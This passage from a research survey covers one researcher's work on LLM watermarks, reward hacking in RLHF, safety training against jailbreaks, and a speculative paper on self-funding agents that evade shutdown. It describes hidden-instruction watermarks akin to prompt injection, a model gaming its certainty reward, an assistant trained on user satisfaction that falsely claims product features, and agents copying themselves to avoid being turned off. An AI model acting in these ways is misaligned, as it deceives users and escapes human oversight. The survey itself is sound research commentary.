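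Their favourite example is the in-context watermark, which Liu, Zhao, Christopher Kruegel, Song and Yuheng Bu had introduced earlier in 2025 in *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*. It needs no access to how the model picks tokens. Suppose a conference bans chatbot-written reviews. The organisers hide an instruction in each submitted PDF, perhaps in white-on-white text, to favour words that begin with certain letters. If a reviewer uploads the paper, the chatbot may follow the instruction, and the organisers can count initial letters in the review much as a green-list detector counts tokens.

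The other variants use invisible characters, particular words, or sentences whose first letters spell something. *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2024) had already described a related method, in which a model writes the watermarking instructions. Liu and colleagues think organisers rather than authors should insert the instruction, since an author could use it to discredit a bad review.

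They expect the method to improve as models get better at following instructions, which developers want anyway. This argument is only partly convincing, because hidden commands in someone else's document are also a standard way to hijack an AI system, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore them or warn the user. A reviewer who knows about the trick can also look for the hidden text. The method may catch careless reviewers, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for much more.

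The best argument against the incentives approach is that governments should simply require watermarks, as they require seat belts. The public bears the harms of unlabelled AI text, so no company gains enough from preventing them. A rule that binds every company would also remove the competitive disadvantage that Liu and colleagues put first. They reply that regulation is slow, differs between countries and is hard to apply to models that people run on their own computers. The last objection is the strongest, but it applies equally to voluntary watermarks.

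Existing laws require less for text than this debate might suggest. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, but mentions watermarks only as one possible method. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues could name only one voluntarily deployed text watermark, Google's SynthID in the Gemini app and website. OpenAI had decided against deploying the one that Scott Aaronson designed for it. Pan's blog post *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (May 2026) reports that Gemini's text was still marked and OpenAI's system was still a prototype. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026), a review by another group, also treats the risk of losing users to rivals that don't watermark their text as a barrier to adoption.

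Google's experience is some evidence against that explanation, however, because the company has kept its watermark since 2024 and would have had reason to drop it if users were leaving over it. Most users probably do not know it is there. The effect on quality may be a better reason for caution. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) compares the same models with and without six text watermarks, including a SynthID-style one and GumbelSoft, which Zhao helped develop, and reports that watermarks can introduce factual errors. The experiments used open models, so they do not show that SynthID causes Gemini to make more mistakes.

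Another way to reduce resistance would be to stop using watermarks against individuals. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues for using them to measure how much AI content circulates in a workplace or on a platform. Employees would have less reason to object because nobody would be checking their individual documents. Liang and colleagues had already estimated the amount of AI content in peer reviews without a watermark, and a watermark would make such estimates more accurate.

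## Rewards, safety training, agents and present role, 2025 to 2026

Zhao kept working on watermarks at Berkeley, but from early 2025 he also studied how training shapes a model's behaviour. Much of this research is about rewards, the scores that determine which answers training makes more likely.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. But the reward model only approximates what people want. If it scores long answers slightly too high, for example, training can make the answers longer and longer, whether or not they get better. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured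 reward without doing what the developers wanted it to encourage.

### Limiting the reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed putting a ceiling on the reward. Their method, Preference as Reward, converts the reward model's score r into

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt from the model as it was before RLHF. An answer that scores the same as this reference gets 0.50. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998. The first two points add 0.38 and the next four only 0.12, so further gains barely count. The result is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the old one.

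There are two reasons for this shape. A very high score may come from a flaw in the reward model, so pushing the score that high should earn little extra reward. Very large rewards also make training unstable. PPO, the algorithm in the main experiments, trains another model, called a critic, to predict rewards, and adjusts the language model according to how far the actual reward differs from the prediction. When rewards vary widely, the critic predicts badly and the adjustments become erratic. Fu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the variance of the total reward, but at their own settings this limit is a million, so it explains very little.

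The main test used Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. Another language model compared Gemma's answers after RLHF with its answers before. After one pass through the data with ordinary RLHF, Gemma's new answers won only 0.1 percent of the comparisons, adjusted for length, and were more than twice as long as before. With Preference as Reward, they won 70.8 percent. The next best method, which rescales each reward between the lowest and highest seen so far, reached 67.0 percent.

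The comparison with ordinary RLHF probably overstates the new method's advantage. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, and the penalty in this test was very weak. In a separate experiment, a stronger penalty improved ordinary RLHF too. On a second dataset, ordinary RLHF went wrong with three of four base models, while Preference as Reward went wrong with none. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic, which supports the researchers' explanation.

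Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does little to improve a model's peak performance. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer during training, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### When the reward is user satisfaction

A ceiling helps more when the reward model makes mistakes than when it works as intended but measures the wrong thing, such as whether customers like what they hear. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the second problem. The study came mainly from Princeton, and Zhao was third of its six authors. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without caring whether it is true.

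Their Bullshit Index uses two numbers for each statement. The first, p, is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. The second, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is

1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two numbers across many statements. Suppose p is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for four statements. A model that affirms the first two and denies the others has an index of 0.01. If it also affirms the third, the index rises to 0.35. A model that always says the opposite of its multiple-choice answers would score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on those answers. The index therefore measures indifference to the truth, and a consistent liar passes.

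In the main experiment, an AI shopping assistant helped users who wanted a product with a particular feature. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the assistant could see that the cheapest product had the feature. In another third it could see that the product lacked it, and in the rest the information was missing. Before RLHF, a Llama-3-8B assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases where it did not and 20.9 percent of cases where the information was missing. After RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9 and 84.5 percent, and the index rose by 0.285.

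Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's claims no longer followed the facts, although it had not become much more confused about them. Users were still happier, and gave more than 80 percent of the answers the top satisfaction rating. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, did the most harm to their purchases. Its estimated harm, on the study's own scale, rose from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after.

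The figures for false claims are reliable because the researchers knew exactly what information the assistant had. The labels for paltering and other misleading language are much less reliable, since agreement between people who judged the same answers was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. RLHF increased the four kinds of misleading language by 27 to 58 percent in the shopping test, but by only 8 to 10 percent on a new benchmark of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. The study is good evidence against rewarding immediate satisfaction, but RLHF may do less harm when the people giving feedback can check the facts first.

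### Safety training with two aims

Developers also use human preferences to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Zhao's earlier work on weak-to-strong jailbreaking showed that attackers could get around this training. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) traced part of the weakness to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular, simpler alternative to RLHF.

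DPO trains on pairs of answers, here a refusal and a harmful reply, and widens the gap between their probabilities. As the gap widens, the push toward the refusal weakens. At the paper's settings, its strength falls from 0.5 to 0.007 once the refusal's logit has risen by 10 relative to the harmful reply's. DPO can therefore make one harmful reply unlikely without making the refusal likely, so the model may still give other unsafe answers.

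The new method separates the two aims. It trains the model to refuse, even when an unsafe answer has already begun, and the push toward refusal does not weaken as the gap grows. It also trains the model to make harmful content less likely. A weighted version emphasizes the words that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". Harmless examples help preserve the model's other abilities.

The researchers tested whether Llama-3-8B would continue an unsafe answer that had already begun. The original model did so in 54.7 percent of cases, the DPO version in 21.0 percent, the dual-objective version in 5.5 percent and the weighted version in 3.4 percent. The weighted version's score on a common-sense reasoning test hardly changed. Training the model to refuse after an unsafe opening, a method from earlier work, reduced the failure rate to 7.1 percent on its own, so most of the improvement comes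 from that training.

The method worked less well in long conversations, where the failure rate fell only from 52.1 to 44.7 percent. A rival method that changes the model's internal representations lowered it to 21.3 percent. The weighted version also refused 44.0 percent of harmless requests, slightly more than the original model's 40.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on longer conversations might help, since their refusal examples included none.

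### A model's certainty as its reward

RLHF needs human judgments. In mathematics and programming, developers can check answers automatically instead, but someone still has to supply the correct solutions or tests. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to train models without human judgments, correct solutions or tests. Their coauthors included Song and Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor known for work on reinforcement learning.

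Their reward is self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song had earlier used to pick the best of several answers. At each step of an answer, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

−(1/V) · Σ log(V · p_j),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p_j is the probability of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61.

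The method, called Intuitor, has the model write seven answers to each problem. Training then makes the answers with above-average certainty more likely and the others less likely. It doesn't use any information about which answers are correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, before and after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Test | Before training | Trained with correct answers | Trained with self-certainty |
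|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

Self-certainty was slightly worse for mathematics but better for code, even though the training problems contained no code. The researchers noticed that the trained models often explained their reasoning before writing a program, and they think this helped.

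Some of the gains came from learning to respond properly to prompts. A smaller Qwen model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent, but before training it had mostly answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. It must already have been able to do much of the mathematics. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found that the early gains from such rewards came mainly from following instructions better, with only a small improvement in reasoning.

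Zhao and colleagues found that the method failed when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. The model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its certainty score, and its accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. This did not happen when the current model scored its own answers, so they concluded that updating the scorer prevented reward hacking.

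Later experiments contradict that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that performance usually improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level, although a model specialised in mathematics kept improving. Models that already followed instructions well gained little. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on three small models. On two, accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero while certainty rose.

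*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Rewards of this kind strengthen the answers the model already tends to give. If its confident answers are mostly right, accuracy rises at first, but training reinforces its confident mistakes too. The paper compares five such rewards and argues that all of them eventually fail, though self-certainty was among the slowest to get worse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports this explanation with a related method that treats the model's most common answer as correct. Training became stable when the researchers removed the cases where that answer was wrong.

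Intuitor still has some use. Lu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, found that the best version of each model during Intuitor training beat the starting model on average across 12 benchmarks. One model improved from 24.0 to 34.5 percent, but another only from 24.7 to 24.9. However, they needed problems with known answers to find the best version, and Intuitor was supposed to make such answers unnecessary.

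Self-certainty therefore seems suited to short training runs that bring out abilities a model already has. Zhao and colleagues also hoped that internal rewards would help train models whose work is too advanced for people to judge. That case is much harder because nobody could tell when the model had become confidently wrong.

### Agents that pay their own way

Zhao's most speculative recent paper, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is about AI systems that could keep running outside their owners' control. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acts online without ongoing human involvement and obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running. Such an agent would adapt to changing conditions and move or copy itself so that no single company could easily shut it down. Present-day agents usually depend on a person or company that pays the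 bills and can turn them off.

Qu and colleagues call these systems "a near-term possibility". They argue that the necessary parts already exist separately, including agents that do paid work and services that let software make payments and rent computers. An agent could fund itself once its expected income covered its running costs, which might be possible in one narrow line of work.

They acknowledge that agents still make errors that build up over long tasks, and that an agent that modifies itself may lose abilities. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. The best agents in 2025 completed only 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. Even a much higher score would not show whether an agent could find clients or make a profit.

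Because such an agent could move between countries and providers, Qu and colleagues doubt that penalties after the fact would be enough. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power, making fully automated participation in markets more costly, and checking that users of sensitive services are human. They also consider giving agents a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's, so that people could sue an agent and courts could fine it or freeze its funds. Those who helped deploy the agent or profited from it would remain liable.

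They also answer several objections. Developers might prefer agents they can control, but Qu and colleagues reply that an agent tied to one platform can lose its income when the platform suspends it. The threat of liability might deter most people, but some would release an agent anonymously, as an experiment or out of malice. Cloud companies and governments could shut agents down, but Qu and colleagues argue that this "affects prevalence, not existence".

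That last reply is a large concession, because the harm these agents could do depends heavily on how many there are and how long they last. According to the paper, they would persist only if new copies started faster than existing ones could be removed, but it estimates neither rate. Qu and colleagues respond that even a few agents could matter, as early malware did. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon such agents will appear.

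### Present post

*Self-Sovereign Agent* lists Zhao at UC Berkeley in a version dated April 2026. His last confirmed post is the postdoctoral position with Song. A later revision of the reward-shaping paper, which cites 2026 conference proceedings, also lists him at Berkeley, but this is weaker evidence of where he works now because researchers often keep the affiliation they had when they did the work. He is also a mentor at MATS.
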